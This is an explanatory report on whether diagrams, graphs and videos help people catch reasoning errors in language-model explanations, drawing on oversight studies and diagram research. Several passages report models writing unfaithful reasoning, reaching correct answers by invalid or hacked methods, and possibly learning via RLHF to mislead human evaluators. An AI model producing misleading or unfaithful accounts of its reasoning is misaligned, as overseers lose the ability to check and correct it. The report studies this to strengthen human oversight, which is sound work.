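# Whether Visual Explanations Help People Catch Reasoning Errors in AI Outputs That Text Leaves Undetected

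## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, usually explain their answers to hard questions. The explanation is nearly always text, such as a numbered list of steps or a few paragraphs, and sometimes runs to several pages. People deciding whether to act on an answer look for mistakes in this text but miss some. Researchers in AI and human-computer interaction have therefore begun to present explanations in other forms, such as diagrams, graphs, animations and narrated videos, and to ask whether people check them better that way.

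*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a small example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, the model wrote that the Salar is a large salt flat in Argentina, that the river is in India, and that the two are very far apart on different continents. It concluded that neither is south of the other "in a meaningful geographic sense" and answered no. The facts are true and the prose is orderly, but the inference is wrong. "South of" compares latitudes, regardless of distance, and Argentina's salt flats lie south of India's rivers. When the researchers swapped the two names, the model compared hemispheres and answered correctly. A world map with both places marked would show the salt flat far below the river, but it would take an experiment to find out whether readers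 who missed the mistake in the text would then notice it.

This report examines whether people catch reasoning errors in a visual explanation that they miss when they read the same reasoning as text. Ku, Chong and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of this claim in *TheoremExplainAgent*, writing that video explanations of theorems expose flaws that text hides.

### Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards

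A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before or alongside its answer. A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so earlier steps can shape the answer. Some models write a trace because the user tells them to think step by step, while others do it without being asked because their developers trained them to.

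An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. A model writes it to support an answer that is already fixed, and this may not be the model that produced the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 solved exam problems and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations.

Most users of commercial chatbots see neither of these in pure form. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what looks like a summary instead of the raw trace. So a person who believes she is reading the model's reasoning is often reading a summary of it, which can leave out a faulty step or add one.

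Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It need not report every internal computation. Researchers can test faithfulness by replacing a step with its negation and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not use that step to reach its answer. They can also plant a false hint, such as the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in a geometry problem. If the model then answers 32 without mentioning the hint, its written steps were not the real reason for its answer.

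*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) separates reasoning traces that take part in the model's computation from traces that mainly rationalise a conclusion after the fact. Both kinds appear before the answer, so a trace's position doesn't show which kind it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility because an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still leave out the computations that mattered.

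Faithfulness also differs from correctness. An explanation is faithful but wrong if a model reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately, and it is correct but unfaithful if the model remembers an answer and then writes a flawless proof of it. Barez and colleagues blur this distinction a little, since they list logical soundness among the marks of a faithful trace while granting that a model can itself reason incorrectly. The distinction is still useful for someone looking for reasoning errors, who checks the argument as presented, in text or as a picture, and can do so well without learning anything about how the model reached its answer.

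### Wrong answers and wrong steps

A reasoning error is a step that is false or does not follow, whether or not the final answer is wrong. If a model writes out all its steps and reaches a wrong answer, at least one step must be an error, because true steps that follow from one another cannot lead to a false answer. But a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

Arcuschin and colleagues found such a case in a problem from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The task was to find every positive whole number *n* for which positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. To rule out larger values, it tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere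 in its trace. The step is invalid because one failed example does not rule out the infinitely many other possibilities. The same model, asked in a fresh conversation whether the step was an obviously invalid deduction, answered that it was. A grader who checked only the final answer would give this solution full credit.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes solution hacking, in which a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, searching or enumerating where the problem calls for a derivation. Some of these solutions contain reasoning errors, for instance when the model recalls a likely answer and checks that it fits the stated conditions but never rules out the alternatives. Others may not. One model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd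 numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model sidestepped the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer correct, and a person looking for reasoning errors would be right not to flag it.

Errors also differ in kind, and there is no reason to expect one type of display to help with all of them. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses nine types of error in school mathematics: calculation errors, counting errors, unit conversion errors, wrong operators, wrong values from the problem, confused formulas, contradictory steps, invented facts and missing steps. Missing steps differ from the rest because every line on the page may be true, even though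 one line does not follow from the line above it.

### Detection, localisation and diagnosis

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose two short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm, and writes these four steps, which adapt an illustration in Barez and colleagues:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. By the Pythagorean theorem, the square of the third side is 5² + 12² = 169.
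3. The third side is √169 = 16 cm.
4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

The answer, 30 cm, is right, but step 3 gives the wrong square root of 169. Step 4 uses the correct value, 13, with no mention of the change.

Detection means correctly judging that an explanation contains an error. A reader who says "something is wrong here" has detected the error, even if she cannot say where it is. She has not detected it if she approves the whole explanation because its last line gives the perimeter as 30, which she knows is correct.

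Localisation is pointing to the step where the error occurs, here step 3. This is harder than it looks because a reader might well wonder at step 4 where the 13 came from and blame that step, although 13 is the true length.

Diagnosis means saying what went wrong in the model's reasoning. In this example, a good diagnosis would be that the model set up the theorem and added the squares correctly but took the square root wrongly. "The model does not know the Pythagorean theorem" would be a bad diagnosis, because step 2 applies the theorem correctly. The text does not show why the square root was wrong. The model may have confused 169 with 256, whose root is 16, or it may have just slipped.

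*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three tasks to test how well language models mark mathematics solutions. A model has to judge whether a solution is correct, name the first faulty step and explain the fault, and it can earn credit for the explanation only if it gets the other two right. A solution with the right final answer but flawed reasoning counts as incorrect. Asking for the first faulty step also makes sense in human studies, because one early mistake can invalidate every step after it. People, too, may succeed at one of the three tasks and fail at another. A display might make viewers suspect an error without showing them where to look, or lead them to the faulty step but leave them unable to explain the fault.

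### Kinds of visual explanation

A visual explanation presents a model's reasoning or evidence using spatial layout, pictures or motion. These displays vary widely, and what they show matters most for catching errors. Some show the steps of the reasoning and how they connect. Others show the input evidence, which is the parts of the question or image that the model used. A third kind shows the subject matter itself, such as a triangle or a map.

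| Kind | What the viewer sees | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | Written steps with colour on selected words | The reasoning and the input evidence behind it |
| Node-and-arrow graph | Boxes for steps or values, with arrows between them | The reasoning |
| Static diagram | A drawing of the thing under discussion | The subject matter |
| Saliency map | The input with some regions lit up | The input evidence |
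| Silent animation | A drawing that changes over time, without speech | The subject matter |
| Narrated video | An animation with a voice-over | The subject matter on screen, the reasoning in the voice-over |

Highlighted text is the visual format closest to ordinary prose. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the model first rewrites the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its answer with matching tags wherever it uses one of them. A script turns the tags into colours, so the reader can trace a number in the answer back to its place in the question. However, the model chooses what to tag, so a fact it overlooked may well stay uncoloured.

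In Zhou and colleagues' graphs, each node is a quantity from the problem, an intermediate value or the result, and each arrow is the operation that links them. The triangle would become a short chain from 5 and 12 through 169 to 16, with a 13 that no arrow leads to, and the viewer would still have to notice the missing arrow. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that goes further by drawing a red path from a faulty step to the answer that depends on it. Marking the suspect step does part of the checking for the viewer, so a study of such a display measures the combined effect of the marking and the layout.

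A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an input said to have influenced a model's output. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for image-recognition systems, describes programs that make these maps by analysing signals inside the trained model, or by altering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. According to *SketchXplain* (2026), the main weakness of a saliency map is that it points to a region without giving its meaning. A bright patch over a dog's ear shows where the influence came from, but not whether the model treated the patch as an ear. The map can reveal that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but it can't reveal a faulty reasoning step because it doesn't show any steps.

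Static diagrams, silent animations and narrated videos depict the subject, so a person or program has to translate words into lengths, positions and movements. Ku and colleagues do this with Manim, a programming library for mathematical animation, and add a synthetic voice. A drawing of a sentence can contain things that the sentence never specified, while colouring the sentence leaves its wording unchanged.

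### Human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when it goes wrong. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A doctor overseeing an AI that reads scans, for example, can overrule a mistaken reading only if she notices the mistake or at least doubts the reading. According to the paper, oversight by error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. Changing how an output is presented mainly affects how detectable its errors are. It doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a system, and it can't replace knowledge of the field.

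This is becoming a legal requirement in the European Union. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the starting date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 14 calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not specify whether they should use words or pictures.

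According to the same article, overseers should stay aware of over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is something people do, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer on a tight deadline may distrust a model's code and still use it, even though it contains a security flaw. A study that asks people only how much they trust an explanation therefore doesn't measure over-reliance.

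In the triangle example, a reader who misses the error in step 3 isn't harmed, because 30 cm is correct, but she would be if she used the same method on another triangle. The problem is more serious when nobody knows the answer in advance, which is the usual reason for asking a model. The overseer then has no answer key, and if she can't test the result in some other way, she has to judge it by its steps.

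## What people miss when they check written reasoning

People catch fewer errors in written explanations than one might hope, and visual explanations have to improve on that. Most experiments give people an AI's answer with a written explanation and count how often they accept the answer when it is wrong. Few ask them whether the reasoning contains an error, so much of the evidence about how well people detect reasoning errors is indirect.

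### Readers who cannot work out the answer

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person, in one of five groups of 25, judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation defending the answer, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it.

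| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column, so nobody did well. The trace made readers more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without it.

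Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong. But traces did better in their study than this conclusion implies. Readers of traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as readers of two-sided explanations. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls false trust, was highest with no explanation (47.3%, against 41.9% for traces). The two-sided explanation still looks better for an overseer who needs to stop bad answers, because it was the only format that clearly lowered the third column. However, its advantage over no explanation is about seven judgements in a hundred, and the main text gives no significance tests. The two-sided format also gives the reader ready-made objections, a change in content that a diagram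 could present just as well as prose.

Prior knowledge mattered too. Readers who said they already knew how to solve a problem did best with the bare answer (80.0% correct, against 63.6% with a trace). Those who could not solve it did worst with the bare answer (46.7%, against 58.9% with a trace). These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense because an explanation can distract someone who has a better way of checking.

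Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the explanations afterwards. Readers accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may be a useful sign of an error.

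### When a written explanation helps

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best result for text explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. They counted a recovery when someone rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one, which is harder than detecting the error. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors, while people who also read an explanation by ChatGPT-5 recovered from 47.5%. Those who read the explanation also accepted more of the right answers (89.2% versus 62.5%).

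Text can help people catch errors, at least in groups of 20, but even with the explanation, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which the solver picks the panel that completes a pattern of shapes. Among 100 people in five groups, those who read a model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant. In a smaller study, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and then an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy barely changed, from 49.8% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

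The contrast may arise because readers can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the question's wording, but must turn an explanation of a shape puzzle back into shapes before they can check it. This is a guess, since the two tasks also used different models. If it is right, drawings should help most with spatial problems.

Some explanations give the reader nothing to check. An explanation that describes a student's absences and study hours can be entirely true and still not settle whether the student passed a class. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely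 persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but they were no more or less accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that this is because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found something similar in real work. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide which of 48 entries should advance in a global health challenge at MIT Solve, a platform that funds ventures with a social purpose. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some also saw a written rationale for it. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria the rationale made no difference, perhaps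 because screeners could look those up in the application.

The later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, but rationales did not improve quality over recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in the trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version as finding that narratives "suppress productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects a flawed recommendation. The conference abstract is more cautious, reporting only "concerning evidence" that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

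Mouse-tracking data from the same experiment, however, show that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. Engaging with an explanation may lead people to doubt it, but it is equally possible that people who already had doubts looked for reasons to support them.

### Reasoning with known errors in it

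Unlike these experiments, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge the reasoning separately from the answer. The researchers had GPT-4 reason step by step about everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, and give a verdict of morally wrong or not. They then broke some of the chains of reasoning by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. About 800 online workers each saw one scenario and answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. A verdict counts as "right" if it matches the majority opinion recorded in the dataset.

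| Reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict was right | Reported an error when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice. When the verdict was right, 69% of readers did not flag them, although Park and colleagues concede that some steps may have seemed too obvious to state. Omissions are also common in practice. In a set of 1,200 reasoning chains from six models, the proprietary models left something out 36–42% of the time. Those models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

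The verdict made a large difference in every row. Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who agree with a conclusion look less closely at the reasoning behind it. The first row suggests another explanation, because a wrong verdict raised reports of error by 23 points even when the reasoning was sound, compared with 17 to 27 points when it was broken. Readers who disliked the verdict became readier to call anything faulty, and there is little sign that they got better at telling broken reasoning from sound. Some of those 27% may have had a point, since a reader who is sure the conclusion is wrong can reasonably suspect a bad premise. But they were inferring the error from the conclusion instead of finding it in the steps.

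The researchers also varied the tone by having GPT-4 insert words such as "definitely" or "might" into the chains without changing the content. When the verdict was right, 38.3% of readers reported an error with neutral wording and 31.2% with confident wording. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 62.3% and 52.0%. The rates for hedged wording were close to those for neutral wording (36.4% and 61.5%), which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that hedging encourages more careful judgement.

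These averages seem to include the sound chains, because they match the main results only when those chains are counted. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms. But confident wording also lowered detection of each kind of error, by up to ten points, with the largest drop for missing steps.

Crowd workers judging a single moral scenario are in a very different position from an engineer checking a calculation. People tend to approach moral verdicts from what they already believe, so the verdict may have a weaker effect on readers who have no prior opinion.

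### Knowing what the model relied on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which of a model's written steps it relied on. They used reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for school mathematics problems. To check whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the model had depended on the deleted sentence.

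In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." This step depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to something else. A more obvious candidate is an earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the problem itself.

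In a study by Levy and colleagues, 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which mattered, and included a hint about how the later sentence would change. On average, participants got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A technical background did not help, and neither did taking longer over a question. The most popular choice for each question was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance.

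None of this measures whether people can detect errors, because the models had solved every problem correctly and nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes. Someone could fail every question in this test and still notice at once if the model multiplied 3 by 60 and got 200. The result does cast doubt on people's ability to diagnose errors, because explaining why a model went wrong requires some idea of what it was relying on. It also matters for node-and-arrow graphs. An arrow from the restated problem to "Each sprint is 60 meters" would correctly show the structure of the argument, but it would mislead a viewer who took it to show the model's process.

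### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Text may be getting harder to check. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of, so a model might earn approval either by being right or by seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that people made more mistakes when evaluating a model's answers after this training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming.

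That evidence has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training set-up unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they repeated one of the experiments in a more realistic form, the model stopped gaining reward by exploiting the set-up, and training raised its accuracy above 70%. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They repeated only one experiment, and it is still unclear how much this training hides errors from readers, so the 2024 figures are a bad baseline for judging visual explanations.

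### Why errors get through, and what a picture could change

The best-supported cause of missed errors is a form of confirmation bias in which people rely on their agreement with the conclusion instead of checking the reasoning. In Park and colleagues' experiment, trust in the system correlated positively with agreement with the verdict (0.82) and negatively with error detection (−0.45). Changing the format alone seems unlikely to fix this, because people can judge a diagram by the verdict at the bottom just as they can judge a paragraph by the verdict at the end. Hiding the verdict until people have judged the steps might help, but designers can also do that with plain text.

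A confident tone also discourages checking, but only up to a point. When Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o argue in an extremely persuasive style, people relied on it somewhat less than on the milder explanations and took longer to decide, perhaps because they noticed how hard it was trying to persuade them. Format could plausibly matter here, because a graph of quantities and operations has no place for words like "clearly" or "without doubt", whereas the narration in a video can still sound confident.

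People may miss errors because the reasoning traces are long. Checking a long trace takes effort, and a contradiction between two distant steps is easy to miss. However, none of these experiments isolated length. The closest test is Palod and colleagues' comparison of full traces with summaries. Summaries lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 3 points and of right answers by 9, so shortening the text mostly made people accept fewer answers.

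A drawing could keep all the steps and save the reader from searching through them. In the triangle example, a reader has to remember the 16 from step 3 when she reaches the 13 in step 4. A drawing of the triangle would put both numbers on the same side. Missing steps are harder to catch in prose because the reader has to notice that something isn't there, and Park and colleagues' participants did worst at this. A graph could leave the gap visible, as long as the person or program drawing it doesn't fill it in.

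## How drawing a step can expose an error in it

A labelled drawing of the triangle holds much the same facts as the four written steps. If it makes the jump from 16 to 13 easier to catch, that is probably because the facts take less work to use. Cognitive scientists developed this idea in the 1970s and 1980s. They mostly studied how people solve problems with diagrams. Checking someone else's solution is a slightly different task, so applying their theories to it requires some extrapolation.

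### The same information, different amounts of work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways in which a text and a diagram can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a person could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because people notice a smooth curve or a sudden jump on the graph and not in the table. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces the distinction to a 1970s debate about whether people have image-like mental representations, and to a comparison with computers, which can store the same data in forms that suit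 different kinds of processing.

Larkin and Simon describe a text as a sequence of items and a diagram as a set of items organized by location. Someone who needs two facts may have to search the whole text for them, but can often find both in the same place in a diagram. One of their examples is a pulley problem. A rope runs over pulley A. The first weight hangs from the rope's left end, and the right end pulls up on the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also holds up the second weight. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be for everything to stay still.

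In the pulley problem, the second weight is five times the first. If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A carries 1, and the other rope carries 2 because it supports both sides of that pulley. Pulley C therefore lifts the second weight with a force of 4, and the right end of the first rope adds 1. Suppose a model answers 4 because it left out the first rope's pull on the second weight. Someone checking the text has to collect the facts about that weight from several sentences, but in a drawing, everything that holds it up meets at one spot. Everyone Larkin and Simon had watched try this problem began by sketching it. A drawing should save more searching when the text is longer, and *When the Chain Breaks* describes reasoning traces as usually "lengthy and tedious".

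Diagrams also make some things easier to recognise. A line that crosses two parallel lines creates eight angles, which a sentence about the lines may not mention. A reader checking a claim about "alternate interior angles" from text alone has to work out which angles those are, but anyone who knows a little geometry can point to them in a diagram.

Larkin and Simon argue that a diagram is useful only to people who know how to draw conclusions from it, which is why physics students who lack this skill see little point in diagrams. A chess expert notices an open file, a clear column of squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only empty squares. Similarly, an overseer who has never learned to read a force diagram may gain nothing from one.

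Larkin and Simon based their case on computer models of problem solving, not on an experiment with people. A later review, *External Cognition*, agrees with the complaint that researchers had repeatedly shown that pictures help people understand text, but had no clear idea why.

### What a drawing has to settle

A sentence can leave open details that a drawing has to show. "The bank is next to the post office" is true whichever side the bank is on, but anyone who draws the street must put it on one side or the other. Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander, in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), call this property specificity. They argue that it also makes diagrams easy to reason with, because a drawing that can't express many possibilities at once leaves fewer to think through.

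Drawing a vague step can expose an error because the drawing has to be more specific than the text. The sentence "the force then acts on the block" doesn't give a direction, but an arrow showing the force must have one, and a viewer may see that it is wrong. However, the person or program drawing the arrow may have chosen the direction, in which case the viewer has found an error in the drawing and not in the model's reasoning. An illustrator who knows the physics may also draw the correct arrow for a step the model got wrong, which hides the model's error.

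Atsushi Shimojima's *Operational Constraints in Diagrammatic Reasoning* (1996) describes a benefit he called a free ride. If someone draws point A to the left of B and then C to the right of B, the drawing also shows that A is to the left of C, without a separate step. Someone who reads the first two facts in text has to infer the third. The map of the Salar de Arizaro and the Ajay River works the same way. Someone who plots both places from their coordinates doesn't separately draw "south of", but the map shows which place is farther south, and this contradicts the model's answer.

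Free rides can make a contradiction impossible to draw. Suppose a model writes that Anna's house is north of Ben's, that Ben's is north of Carla's and, a page later, that Carla's is north of Anna's. Each sentence looks fine by itself. But an ordinary map showing the first two claims already puts Anna's house north of Carla's, so the person drawing it can't add the third claim and finds the error. If the person or program drawing the map leaves that claim out, the viewer may never learn of the error.

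### An experiment on diagrams in deduction

Statements containing "or" are awkward to draw because a picture normally shows one definite situation. Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993) chose such statements for that reason in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*. In one of their problems, the task is to work out what follows from two statements: Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both; and Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both.

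Five combinations fit the premises. Julia is in Atlanta in four of them, and in the fifth she is elsewhere, Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. The valid conclusion is that either Julia is in Atlanta or both men are in those cities. Bauer and Johnson-Laird expected people to make mistakes because keeping several possibilities in mind at once is hard.

Their preliminary experiment used diagrams in which a symbol stood for the word "or". The symbol was a square box if both parts could be true and a crossed circle if only one could. These diagrams did not help. People drew a correct conclusion 28% of the time with diagrams and 32% with words.

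The main experiment used a diagram that worked like a jigsaw puzzle. The places were slots along a path, the people were pieces that fitted the slots, and the viewer had to work out how to complete the path from one side to the other. Some of the 48 Princeton undergraduates saw an equivalent problem about switches and a light. Each student solved four problems, either in words or as diagrams.

| | Words | Diagrams |
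|---|---|---|
| Preliminary experiment, symbols for "or" | 32% correct | 28% correct |
| Main experiment, pieces and slots | 46% correct | 74% correct |
| Time per problem in the main experiment | 135 seconds | 99 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was highly significant (p < 0.001), and the students were also faster with the diagrams. Bauer and Johnson-Laird conclude that a diagram helps when it makes the alternative possibilities explicit. Much of what is called visual explanation doesn't do this. Putting a sentence in a box and adding an icon still leaves the reader to work out the possibilities, as the symbols for "or" did.

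The students only had to draw conclusions, but the jigsaw diagram could also be used to check them. Suppose a model concluded that Julia must be in Atlanta. A viewer could refute this by taking Julia's piece out, putting Raphael and Paul in their slots, and finding that the path was still complete. People who solve these problems better with the diagram would probably also be better at rejecting wrong solutions, though the experiment did not test this.

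### The star

Ku and colleagues illustrate their claim about videos with chain codes, which are used in image processing to describe a shape's outline as a list of directions. The code 0 means right, and each higher code is a further 45° anticlockwise, so 2 is up and 7 is down and to the right. When the researchers asked a model to explain chain codes, it gave [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1] for a star. A human expert, using one code for each edge and going anticlockwise from the top point, gave [5, 4, 7, 5, 1, 7, 3, 1, 4, 3].

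Anyone walking anticlockwise around a five-pointed star turns left at each point and right at each notch between points, so the turns must alternate. The table lists the turn after each edge in units of 45°, with plus for left and minus for right. The last turn leads back to the first edge.

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
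| Turn | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Expert's code | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Turn | −1 | +3 | −2 | +4 | −2 | +4 | −2 | +3 | −1 | +2 |

A turn of 4 is a half-turn, which could count as left or right. Both half-turns in the expert's code come at points of the star, so they count as left, and the turns alternate between left and right all the way round. The model's code turns left nine times and right once. Drawn on squared paper, its first eight steps make an octagon and the last two retrace the first two sides, so the shape is obviously not a star.

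The expert's code doesn't produce a proper star on squared paper either. With ten steps of one square each, the line ends two squares to the left of where it started, and the star's two lower points fold flat. The code is still acceptable, because it records only rough directions and leaves out edge lengths. Anyone who draws the star has to supply the lengths and exact angles, which is an example of Stenning and Oberlander's specificity. A program that drew both codes mechanically would not produce a star from either, and a viewer might well reject the right answer along with the wrong one. A fairer drawing would start from a proper star and put the model's arrow on each edge. The first edge runs down and to the left from the top point, but the model's arrow for that edge points right.

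Ku and colleagues write that the text in the star example is enough to show that the answer is wrong, and that the video shows why, because its misplaced arrows reveal that the model misunderstood the directions. Their claim is therefore that the video helps diagnose the error, not that text hides it from readers. Their separate experiment with 15 people tested whether viewers detect more errors.

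The diagnosis is open to doubt. The model's answer counts from 0 to 7 and starts again, so the model may have listed the codes in order without following the outline. That would be a different error from misunderstanding what the directions mean, and it is easier to see in the digits than in a drawing. The arrows in the video could also be wrong because of an error in the program that animated them.

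### Which errors leave a visible sign

In the triangle, map and star examples, the drawing shows a mismatch between two things from different sources, such as the model's arrow and the real edge of the star. An error that conflicts with nothing else in the drawing should leave no sign. The table below applies this idea to eight types of error. Its entries are predictions from the theories above, not measurements of what people notice.

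| Error | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Denying that the Salar is south of the river | Yes, if the positions come from an independent source |
| Wrong order | Explaining an event by something that happened later | Yes, an arrow runs backwards on a timeline |
| Wrong size | A third side of 16 cm instead of 13 cm | Yes, if the error is large and the drawing is to scale |
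| Missing link | A 13 that no earlier step produces | Yes in a graph of the steps, often not in a picture of the subject |
| Contradictory step | One side measuring both 16 cm and 13 cm | Yes, if the drawing keeps both values |
| False premise | Treating a triangle as right-angled when it isn't | No, the drawing has a right angle too |
| Misquoted fact | Copying 15 cm from the problem as 12 cm | No, unless the original is next to it |
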